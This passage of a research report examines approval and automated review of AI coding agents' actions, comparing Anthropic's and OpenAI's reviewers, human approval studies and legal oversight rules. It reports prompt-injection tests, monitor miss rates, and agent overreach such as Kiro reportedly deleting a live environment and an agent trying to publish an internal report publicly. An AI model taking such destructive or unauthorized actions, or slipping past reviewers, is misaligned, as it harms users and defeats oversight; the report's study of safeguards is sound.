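| What happens at the limit | A person takes over, or the program stops | Codex abandons the current turn |

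The two products differ most in the evidence they give the reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its private reasoning. It can therefore check that a job number came from a real search, which Anthropic's reviewer cannot do, but it also reads text that the agent or an attacker may have written. Anthropic's experiment supports showing the reviewer less, but only for Anthropic's own model and test cases. Nobody has published a test that changes only what the reviewer sees.

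OpenAI also gives users a more precise way to overrule a refusal, which is to approve one recently blocked action for a single retry. The approval does not extend to similar actions, and the reviewer still examines the retry and can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of block. This is perhaps the closest feature in these products to an industrial permit, since it authorizes one defined action, once.

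*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval, but the reviewer allowed 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask after the other three, so users were interrupted 3 times instead of 720. Most of the improvement in safety over full access probably came from the sandbox, which limited the great majority of actions without review.

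OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and missed 9.7%. This miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI wrote its cases for the test, while Anthropic's came from real sessions. Anthropic's reviewer also did far better on artificial cases than on real ones, although the artificial cases were leaks, not general overreach. False blocks are equally hard to compare. OpenAI's reviewer refused about 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, but only 0.07% of all actions, because few actions reached it.

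Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer sometimes approved commands it should have blocked in their own adversarial tests. It also never examines what happens inside the sandbox, so they do not regard it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI uses Auto-review internally, alongside a mandatory sandbox and a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

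If too many harmless actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox or adding a narrow rule, which is sensible advice for any of these products. Kiro's rules settled about 70% of actions in a week of internal use, and its reviewer handled the rest. The reviewer passed about 2% of its cases to the user as uncertain, an outcome that the other two reviewers do not have in the same form. Giri and Raina do not report how many dangerous actions it missed.

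### Tests by outside groups

Two outside groups have tested auto mode since its release, both working with Anthropic, which published the results in August 2026. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Some of the drop from 12% to 7% could still have come from fitting the reviewer to attacks that Apollo had shared. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent does unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

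Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, running each one ten times, for 720 attempts per model.

| Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded with the reviewer on | Attacks that succeeded with checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero for auto mode is limited evidence that its reviewer works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with the checks off, which left the reviewer almost nothing to stop. In Codex, Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. This test therefore gives stronger evidence for OpenAI's reviewer than for Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's product had the better overall result.

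Ten runs of one scenario also provide less information than ten different scenarios. If the sample is counted as 72 scenarios rather than as individual runs, zero successful attacks is still compatible with attacks succeeding in about 4% of similar situations. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the web browser, which left out the protections in both companies' browser products. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

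## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

People approve some dangerous actions, as automated reviewers do. Anthropic measured how often people do this in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run in either case.

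Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two objected, so readers can calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
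| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

### What a person adds to the reviewer

If every command had needed the consent of both the person and the reviewer, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the reviewer would have stopped alone. One reason is that people and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands. People refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses instead of 6. Two checks of the same text therefore give less protection than their separate catch rates suggest.

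If one action in a thousand is harmful and each review costs $20, having a person review actions alone, at the study's average catch rate, is worth the cost when the potential loss from a harmful action exceeds about $147,000. If the reviewer has already checked the action, adding the same person is worth the cost only above about $3.5 million. The $3.5 million figure is rough because it depends on just six commands.

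People's catch rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may come from differences between testers, because those who get through 50 prompts in a session may be people who approve quickly. More troubling, testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue during the session cannot be the main reason people miss them.

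### How far the result carries over to real work

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read a command before approving it than a developer who could lose a week's work. But people who know they are in an evaluation may be more careful than usual. Researchers could repeat the experiment on real projects, since the planted command never runs.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product and published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the experiment compares misses but not false blocks. A modest bias would not reverse the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the size of the gap in everyday work is uncertain.

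The study is weak evidence about how well a specialist would review one rare, well-presented request. The testers saw the dangerous command as one prompt among many, in the middle of other work, on a system that was not their responsibility. A database administrator, by contrast, might receive one deletion request a week, which names the database, the date of its last backup and the teams that use it. The administrator would have time to check those facts and would have to deal with the consequences. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, which would make little sense if the company expected them to miss six dangerous changes out of seven. The experiment did not test whether specialists do much better.

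### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this rate alone does not show whether they review them carefully. Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users approve by reflex. However, if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. Many of the 3% that users refuse are probably harmless commands they did not want. Researchers have to plant requests that people should refuse to tell careful approval from careless approval.

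Users' settings are more direct evidence that they do not want to review each command. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Sixty-two percent had at some point either turned off the checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

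Survey results are more mixed. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

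In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. If they do, an average over all prompts understates the care they take with the important ones. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so either people overestimate how careful they are or they are more careful when their own work is at risk.

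Developers who carefully review the code their agents write do not seem to be more careful when approving the agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, the figure was 61%, not reliably different from the 67% among the rest. Reviewing the code is not a substitute for reviewing the actions, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any trace in the code it delivers.

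Developers who knew about the risks reported less careful review. Of those aware of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not aware. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, and the difference remained. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action. The data are self-reported and do not show what caused the difference, but they suggest that telling people to be careful will achieve little.

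### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also used its scales for severity and explicit request to compare manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded them. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level.

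These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode cause serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and give the safety systems more to flag. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and some users may have chosen manual approval because a task was risky. Model errors about what users had asked for could distort the comparison further. The result fits the experiment and comes from real work, but without random assignment it is weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

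### Habituation and automation bias

Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Two lines of research that predate AI agents explain why this happens.

Habituation means that people respond less to something as it keeps recurring. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, trace concern about it to studies of consent dialogs and browser warnings. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept a dialog by rule of thumb when it resembles familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt's large 2013 study of browser warnings found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, so inattention is not inevitable.

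Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without looking for independent evidence. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, connect it with Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over the routine work, people supervise it but lose the practice they need to step in when it fails.

If habituation is the main problem, showing users fewer approval prompts should help. Automation bias could persist even with few prompts, and it could get worse as agents improve, because a user whose agent has been right 999 times has little reason to expect trouble on the thousandth.

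Dissanayake and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Some had checked the code, but too generally to expose the fault. A dangerous request is more like a silent defect, since nothing has gone wrong yet when the approval prompt appears.

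Approval prompts sometimes contain too little information for even an attentive person to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents damage files, found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. It attributes 80 of these to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that gave the user too little information, with some reports in both groups. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains.

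### Stating the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information leads to better decisions. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hostile note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the approval prompt shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

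Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the prompt, made twelve decisions apiece. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
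| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Stating the consequence seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, but the groups were small, and after adjustment the difference from the plain log could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests whether they saw the stated consequence or the plain log.

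Better prompts also take longer to answer. At the median times in the table, a developer would spend 54 minutes a day answering 200 short prompts, or an hour and 51 minutes if the prompts stated consequences. The developer would also refuse about 28 harmless requests a day if people were as suspicious in ordinary work as in an experiment where half the requests were unsafe. Detailed prompts are therefore practical only for a small number of decisions.

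The approver, whether a person or a program, must also correctly work out what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an automated approver called Caper that runs a command in an isolated copy of the workspace and observes the effects. If they are harmful, Caper restores the copy to its earlier state and tells the agent why. Approvers that judged only a command's text tended to block both dangerous commands and harmless ones with identical wording, while Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. A person could also use the record of effects to decide whether to approve a command. This method suits changes to files, but it cannot take back an email or a payment that has left the isolated copy.

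### When an interruption helps

People can miss even a clear warning when they are focused on another task. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed something wrong when the screen showed a fixed notice about risks, compared with 20% with a persistent reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work.

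The interruption helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. In a search task, the share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50%, but in an email task, where checking took more effort, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. But people who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

Asking people to approve fewer actions does not by itself ensure that they reject the excessive ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which were excessive because they went beyond the user's request. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. In another group, a model allowed eight of the required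 actions and referred the other ten actions, including all seven excessive ones, to the person. This group approved 46.1% of the excessive actions.

A third group set standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could allow it, forbid it or have the agent ask them. They chose "ask" for 81.4% of their rules. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory, because the prompts people saw depended on the rules they had chosen. Still, the result suggests that people who pick "ask" may be putting off a decision rather than planning to make it carefully.

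Many of the excessive actions in Yan's experiment were mild. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and a user who agrees to a helpful extra has arguably authorized it. Excluding the phone call, people who decided on every action approved 32% of the excessive ones. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because the prompts described each action in plain language and because so many of the requests were excessive. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

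### Approving plans instead of commands

A plan gives a person fewer decisions to make and shows how the steps fit together. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a deployment in which engineers approved 82% of an agent's coding plans.

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners and found that reviewing plans, too, can become a formality. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply approved them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. The researchers then built Waypoint, a tool that lists a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests separately and lets the developer comment on each. Sixteen developers planned one software feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

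With Waypoint, the developers made 20 requests for tests or other evidence, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode. Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes instead of 8.2, including the time the agent spent making changes. The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but they did not score significantly better on a short comprehension quiz. The better plans may have justified their extra confidence, or the clearer layout may just have reassured them.

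In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Taking part in planning and execution helped people repair imperfect plans but did not help them judge when to trust the result. Plausible plans misled them, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse.

Approving a plan does not ensure that the agent follows it, either. Felder and colleagues found that, with Waypoint, agents fulfilled 31 of the 33 requirements that developers had added to the accepted plans, but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary mode. No one in either plan study had to spot a dangerous step, so there is better evidence that plan approval helps clarify what the user wants than that it helps catch harmful actions.

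Many users would welcome fewer, better-placed questions. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from the agent only when something risky or unexpected happened. Salerno and colleagues also describe *When Should Users Check?* (2025), in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to inspecting only the finished result. These preferences do not show that people catch more errors at milestones.

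A prompt could also offer a less intrusive way to reach the same goal. When an agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A plain approval prompt would have made the user choose between publishing and stopping, even though retrying the internal upload might have been enough. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach, and showing whether an action can be undone. Both ideas are sensible and easy to add, but their study did not test whether they change what people approve.

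### Fewer human decisions, or none?

One response to this evidence is to ask people fewer, better questions. The best argument for this is that the user knows things no reviewer can find out. A direct question can settle whether the user agreed to an action, which Anthropic's reviewer most often got wrong. People's poor record also comes largely from conditions that designers control, such as showing people a stream of raw commands while they are doing other work. Human supervision can help under better conditions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, although supervising narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should settle the cases it can decide, refer only the uncertain ones to a person, and say what evidence is missing.

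The other response is to replace human approval with automated review. Its supporters can point out that people still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests with the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every excessive action to people, who approved almost half of them. If the model had blocked everything it referred, none of the excessive actions would have run, but it would also have blocked three actions the user needed. Frequent prompts also lead users to switch off checks altogether, so the realistic alternative to automated review is often no review. Anthropic's staff appear to accept this argument for their own work, since they told the software blogger Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

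The case for replacing human approval with an automated reviewer is strong for routine commands. People who favor fewer, better questions need not object, since they also want most prompts to disappear. The disagreement is about consequential actions. An automated reviewer that misses one in nine clearly dangerous commands is not a sufficient safeguard for a customer database, and it can only predict whether the user would agree. Human approval is not sufficient either if the person approving has no more information than the reviewer.

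Researchers could narrow the disagreement by sending specialists a few approval requests a week for systems they run, stating the consequences of each action, and occasionally including a request they should refuse. Until someone runs that experiment, it makes sense to leave routine actions to software and require human approval only where a mistake would be serious, provided the approver has the time and knowledge to refuse.

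## Who may give the authorization?

An approver needs the authority to decide, and enough time and knowledge to refuse. The usual candidates for approving an AI agent's action are the user who set the task, the owner of the affected system, a second person and another AI.

| Approver | What this approver can judge well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Whether the action serves the purpose of the task | Cannot accept harm on behalf of other people |
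| The system's owner | Who depends on the system and whether it can be restored | May not know why the agent wants the change, and may be slow to answer |
| A second person | Whether the first person has made a mistake or misused their access | May sign without checking, or rely on the same faulty information |
| Another AI | Whether a routine action breaks a stated rule | May share the agent's blind spots, and has nothing to lose if it is wrong |

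### The user and the owner

Surapani and colleagues arrange authority in layers. It passes from the user to the organization that runs the agent, then to the agent, and then to any other agents it delegates to and the tools they call. In a well-designed system, each layer has no more authority than the one before it.

An organization may give an agent permissions that the user lacks. For example, a payroll agent may be able to read every salary because it prepares the monthly payments. If an employee asks it for a colleague's salary, the agent's credentials allow it to look up the figure, but the employee has no right to see it. An agent that complies is a confused deputy, an intermediary that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. To prevent this, the software has to check the request against the employee's rights as well as the agent's.

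When an action affects only the user's own property, the user's approval is enough. If it would delete another team's database, that team must also agree, because it knows which services still use the database and how long restoring it would take. The user must still approve, since only the user can confirm that they wanted the deletion. Process plants divide the decision similarly between the two people who sign a permit.

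### Why the user cannot consent for everyone

People can accept a risk to their own interests, but not to someone else's. A user who lets an agent email out a list of customers' addresses cannot accept the risk for those customers, however clearly the approval prompt described the recipient. The gas release at Deer Park killed a worker outside the crew that had accepted the permit, and the crew could not have accepted the risk for that worker by signing it.

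*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a research agenda, raises but does not answer the question of whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders who have never dealt with it. It also points out that one instruction can lead to several disclosures. An agent booking a restaurant table may give the user's address to one provider and, if that attempt fails, to another. If the booking is for a group, the agent may disclose the friends' details in the same way, although only one person gave the instruction.

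When an agent acts for several people, the agenda suggests group consent and ways for them to negotiate. That could work for a shared calendar, but a company cannot consult every stranger whose records are in its database. Either someone has to represent them, such as the system's owner or a privacy officer, or the organization has to set a rule in advance that no user can override. A rule is less flexible than a human decision, but it applies even when the user doesn't think of the people affected.

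### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive transaction so that no one person can complete it alone. If the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also approve its payment, fraud requires two dishonest people, and an honest mistake goes through only if two people miss it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar principle, separation of privilege, in 1975 and gave the example of a bank's safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys. The equivalent in software is multi-party authorization, in which the system holds an operation until a set number of different people approve it.

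Agents can break this separation without anyone noticing. *EAIR* (2026), a classification of the risks that arise when corporate AI agents work together, gives the hypothetical example of a sales agent that edits liability clauses in a contract to close a deal. Only the legal department may change those clauses, but it receives a final draft with no marked changes and no record of approval.

An engineer who approves their own agent's command should not count as a second reviewer, because the agent is doing the engineer's task with the engineer's access. If the engineer would need a colleague's consent to type the command by hand, the agent's command should need it too. Microsoft is stricter and does not let agents start a multi-party approval.

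The agent also has to be unable to produce the approval itself. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval counts as a second factor only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce it. An approval button that the agent can click fails this test, even if company policy requires a person to click it.

### The Kiro outage at AWS

In mid-December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times linked the outage to the coding agent Kiro. Amazon publicly disputed the report.

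The newspaper's report relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

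Amazon blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". It had told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and it argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that Kiro requests authorization by default. It also stressed that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

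These accounts can both be true. The agent may have chosen a destructive plan and the engineer may have had too much access, in which case both were necessary for the outage. Amazon's public response does not address the reported decision to delete the environment. Amazon is right that anyone with that role could have done the same damage with manual commands, but this doesn't show that an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete a live environment. Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures, and its review of the incident was internal.

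Kiro's default prompt would have gone to the same engineer, whose access was already too broad, so it would not have replaced the missing colleague either.

After the outage, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access, among other safeguards. The Decoder thinks this fits badly with the claim that the cause was simply user error. But peer review would be a reasonable response whether the user or the agent was at fault, because a colleague can stop a person with excessive access as well as an agent with a bad plan. It helps less if the colleague approves the access once and the agent then runs whatever commands it chooses, because nobody has reviewed the deletion.

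The two sides also disagreed about a second outage, which the Financial Times linked to another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon did not extend a similar rule to all AI-assisted work. In March 2026, after separate outages on its retail site, it denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Fortune (2026) reported that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool, and in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A second engineer who checked the advice against the same wiki would probably have missed the error.

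### When two reviewers make the same mistake

The same thing can happen with several reviewers. In another of *EAIR*'s illustrations, the procurement, product and finance departments each file a favourable review of a purchase. The approval lists these as independent confirmations, but all three cite the same dashboard and would share any error in it.

A short calculation shows how much protection is lost. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of dangerous actions, and an action goes ahead only if both allow it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that both miss is *m*². If their mistakes have correlation *r*, the share is:

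*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The correlation is 0 when the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when both always miss the same actions. For two reviewers with the same miss rate *m*, it is defined as (joint miss rate − *m*²) / [*m*(1 − *m*)], where the joint miss rate is the share of actions both miss. Rearranging this definition gives the formula.

Claude Code's automated reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so *m* = 0.11 is realistic. The correlations below are illustrative.

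| Correlation (*r*) | Dangerous actions that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 3.7% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 45% |
| 1 | 11.0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the pair lets through about five times as many dangerous actions as an independent pair would. A company could get the same 6.1% miss rate by pairing the first reviewer with a much worse one that missed 55% of dangerous actions, provided their mistakes were independent. Independence can therefore be worth more than accuracy, but a person who misses six in seven dangerous commands adds little even if their mistakes are completely independent.

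In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that having AI agents both take an action and review it gives a weaker guarantee than using two people. Multi-party authorization works because reviewers bring different knowledge and make relatively unrelated errors, whereas agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots and fall for the same attacks. They advise companies not to rely on review by a second agent as a main safeguard. They consider human review, limits enforced by hardware and formal verification (mathematical proof that software has certain properties) more independent. Their agenda for the whole field draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among its priorities.

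They don't measure the correlation, so the size of the effect is unknown. The correlation probably also varies with the cause of the mistake. Two copies of one model may judge an ambiguous request differently because they see different evidence or their output varies from run to run. But an attacker's wording that deceives one copy has a good chance of deceiving the other, which would push the correlation towards 1 in the cases that a second reviewer is supposed to catch.

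People aren't independent of one another either. Colleagues receive the same training, consult the same wiki and may defer to the same manager. On Piper Alpha, both signatories overlooked the same missing valve. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that fatigue and rubber-stamping could become a systemic risk if people have to approve many actions they did not initiate.

A second human signature can add much less protection than it appears to, but two similar models are still not independent reviewers. Choosing reviewers that differ from each other matters more than adding more of them. For example, an agent's request to delete a database could go to an automated reviewer that checks it against the user's instructions, an ordinary program that confirms a recent backup exists, and the database's owner. Each would consult different evidence. Using models from two developers may also help,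 although they could still miss the same problems if they were trained on similar data.

Adding AI reviewers can also protect against rogue agents. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) analyses a company whose AI agents decide which lake each factory dumps a pollutant into. If one agent makes every decision, it alone is responsible when the fish in a lake die. If three agents control the factories in a suitable arrangement, at least two are responsible whenever that happens. The paper shows that this property, called two-oversight, protects against a single rogue agent. To protect against *k* rogue agents working together, the company needs at least *k* + 1 responsible agents for every harmful outcome.

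The result guarantees that if one agent goes wrong, a well-behaved agent has the power to prevent the harm, but not that this second agent will recognize the danger. If all three agents share a false belief about which chemicals are toxic, the fish will die even though none of them is rogue.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act is the European Union's main binding text on human oversight of AI, but it does not apply yet. It covers only *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes systems intended for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and safety components of certain regulated products. A coding agent that cleans up a company's databases usually would not be covered, however much damage it could do.

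*Article 14*, as presented on the European Commission's page, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must build in the necessary measures or identify measures for the deployer (the organization that uses the system) to implement. These provisions do not generally require a person to approve each consequential action.

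Article 14 has a two-person rule, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

The article also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes this duty as hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The surveys support that criticism, since developers who knew about the risks of agents reported reviewing actions less carefully.

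The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

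The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Companies that follow a harmonized standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, so without the standards they are less certain what adequate oversight involves.

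Official guidance elsewhere addresses agents more directly but is not binding. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit an agent's access and autonomy from the outset and to define the checkpoints at which a person must approve its actions. In the United States, NIST began consulting in February 2026 on how existing identity standards could help organizations identify agents and control what they are authorized to do. A contract or another regulator could make parts of this guidance compulsory.

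### Who answers for an approved action?

Article 14 places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the employee who clicks "allow". It does not settle who must pay compensation if an approved action does harm, which depends on other law and any contracts between the parties. The organization that runs the agent should answer to anyone the agent harms, because it chose the agent, gave it access and decided who would review its actions. The offshore safety case also rests on the idea that the organization running an operation is responsible for it.

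Within the organization, responsibility should follow what each person knew and controlled. The user should answer for the request, the approver for the facts they had or could reasonably have checked, and the person who configured the access for how much damage it allowed. An engineer who approved "python3 setup.py" cannot fairly take all the blame for code the prompt did not show. In explaining the retail incident that involved an AI tool, Amazon acknowledged that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". That explanation comes closer to this standard than Amazon's account of the Kiro outage.

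An AI reviewer cannot take over any of this responsibility. It has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose, so the people who decided to rely on it have to answer for its mistakes. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* uses "responsible" for a formal property of how decisions are divided among agents, which does not give victims anyone to hold to account.

Adding approvers can also leave nobody in charge of the check. *EAIR* calls this a verification vacuum. In its example, a difficult contract passes between procurement, legal and finance, and is signed although nobody has reviewed the unusual terms. Each participant's record points to somebody else. An organization can avoid this by naming one person or program for each check and requiring evidence that the check took place.

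To assign responsibility, investigators also need to know what the approver agreed to. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and be open to challenge later. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. Pollishetty and Cargill examined the programming interfaces of ten software frameworks that run agents and concluded that none produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. If an approver says the prompt described a different action from the one that ran, the only evidence may be a log kept by the company that wants to blame them.

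## What should a permit for an agent contain, and how is it enforced?

A signed record of the exact action would settle most disputes about what an approver agreed to. An industrial permit is such a record, and most of its fields also apply to software. The model form from HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, starts with a title, a reference number that also points to related permits and isolation certificates, the location and the identity of the plant. CITB (2024), the training board for Britain's construction industry, adds the dates and times of the work, a period that should not usually exceed one working day. It also asks for a more specific location than the site's address.

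A fitter with a permit to replace a pump seal can notice that something is wrong with the pump, but software that carries out a permit checks only what its instructions cover. An agent's permit therefore also has to contain the exact command, the condition of the system when the approver agreed, and a test of whether the work succeeded. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on programming such controls, states the principle strictly: an approval covers one exact effect on a system in one exact state, never a goal.

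### A permit to drop a database column

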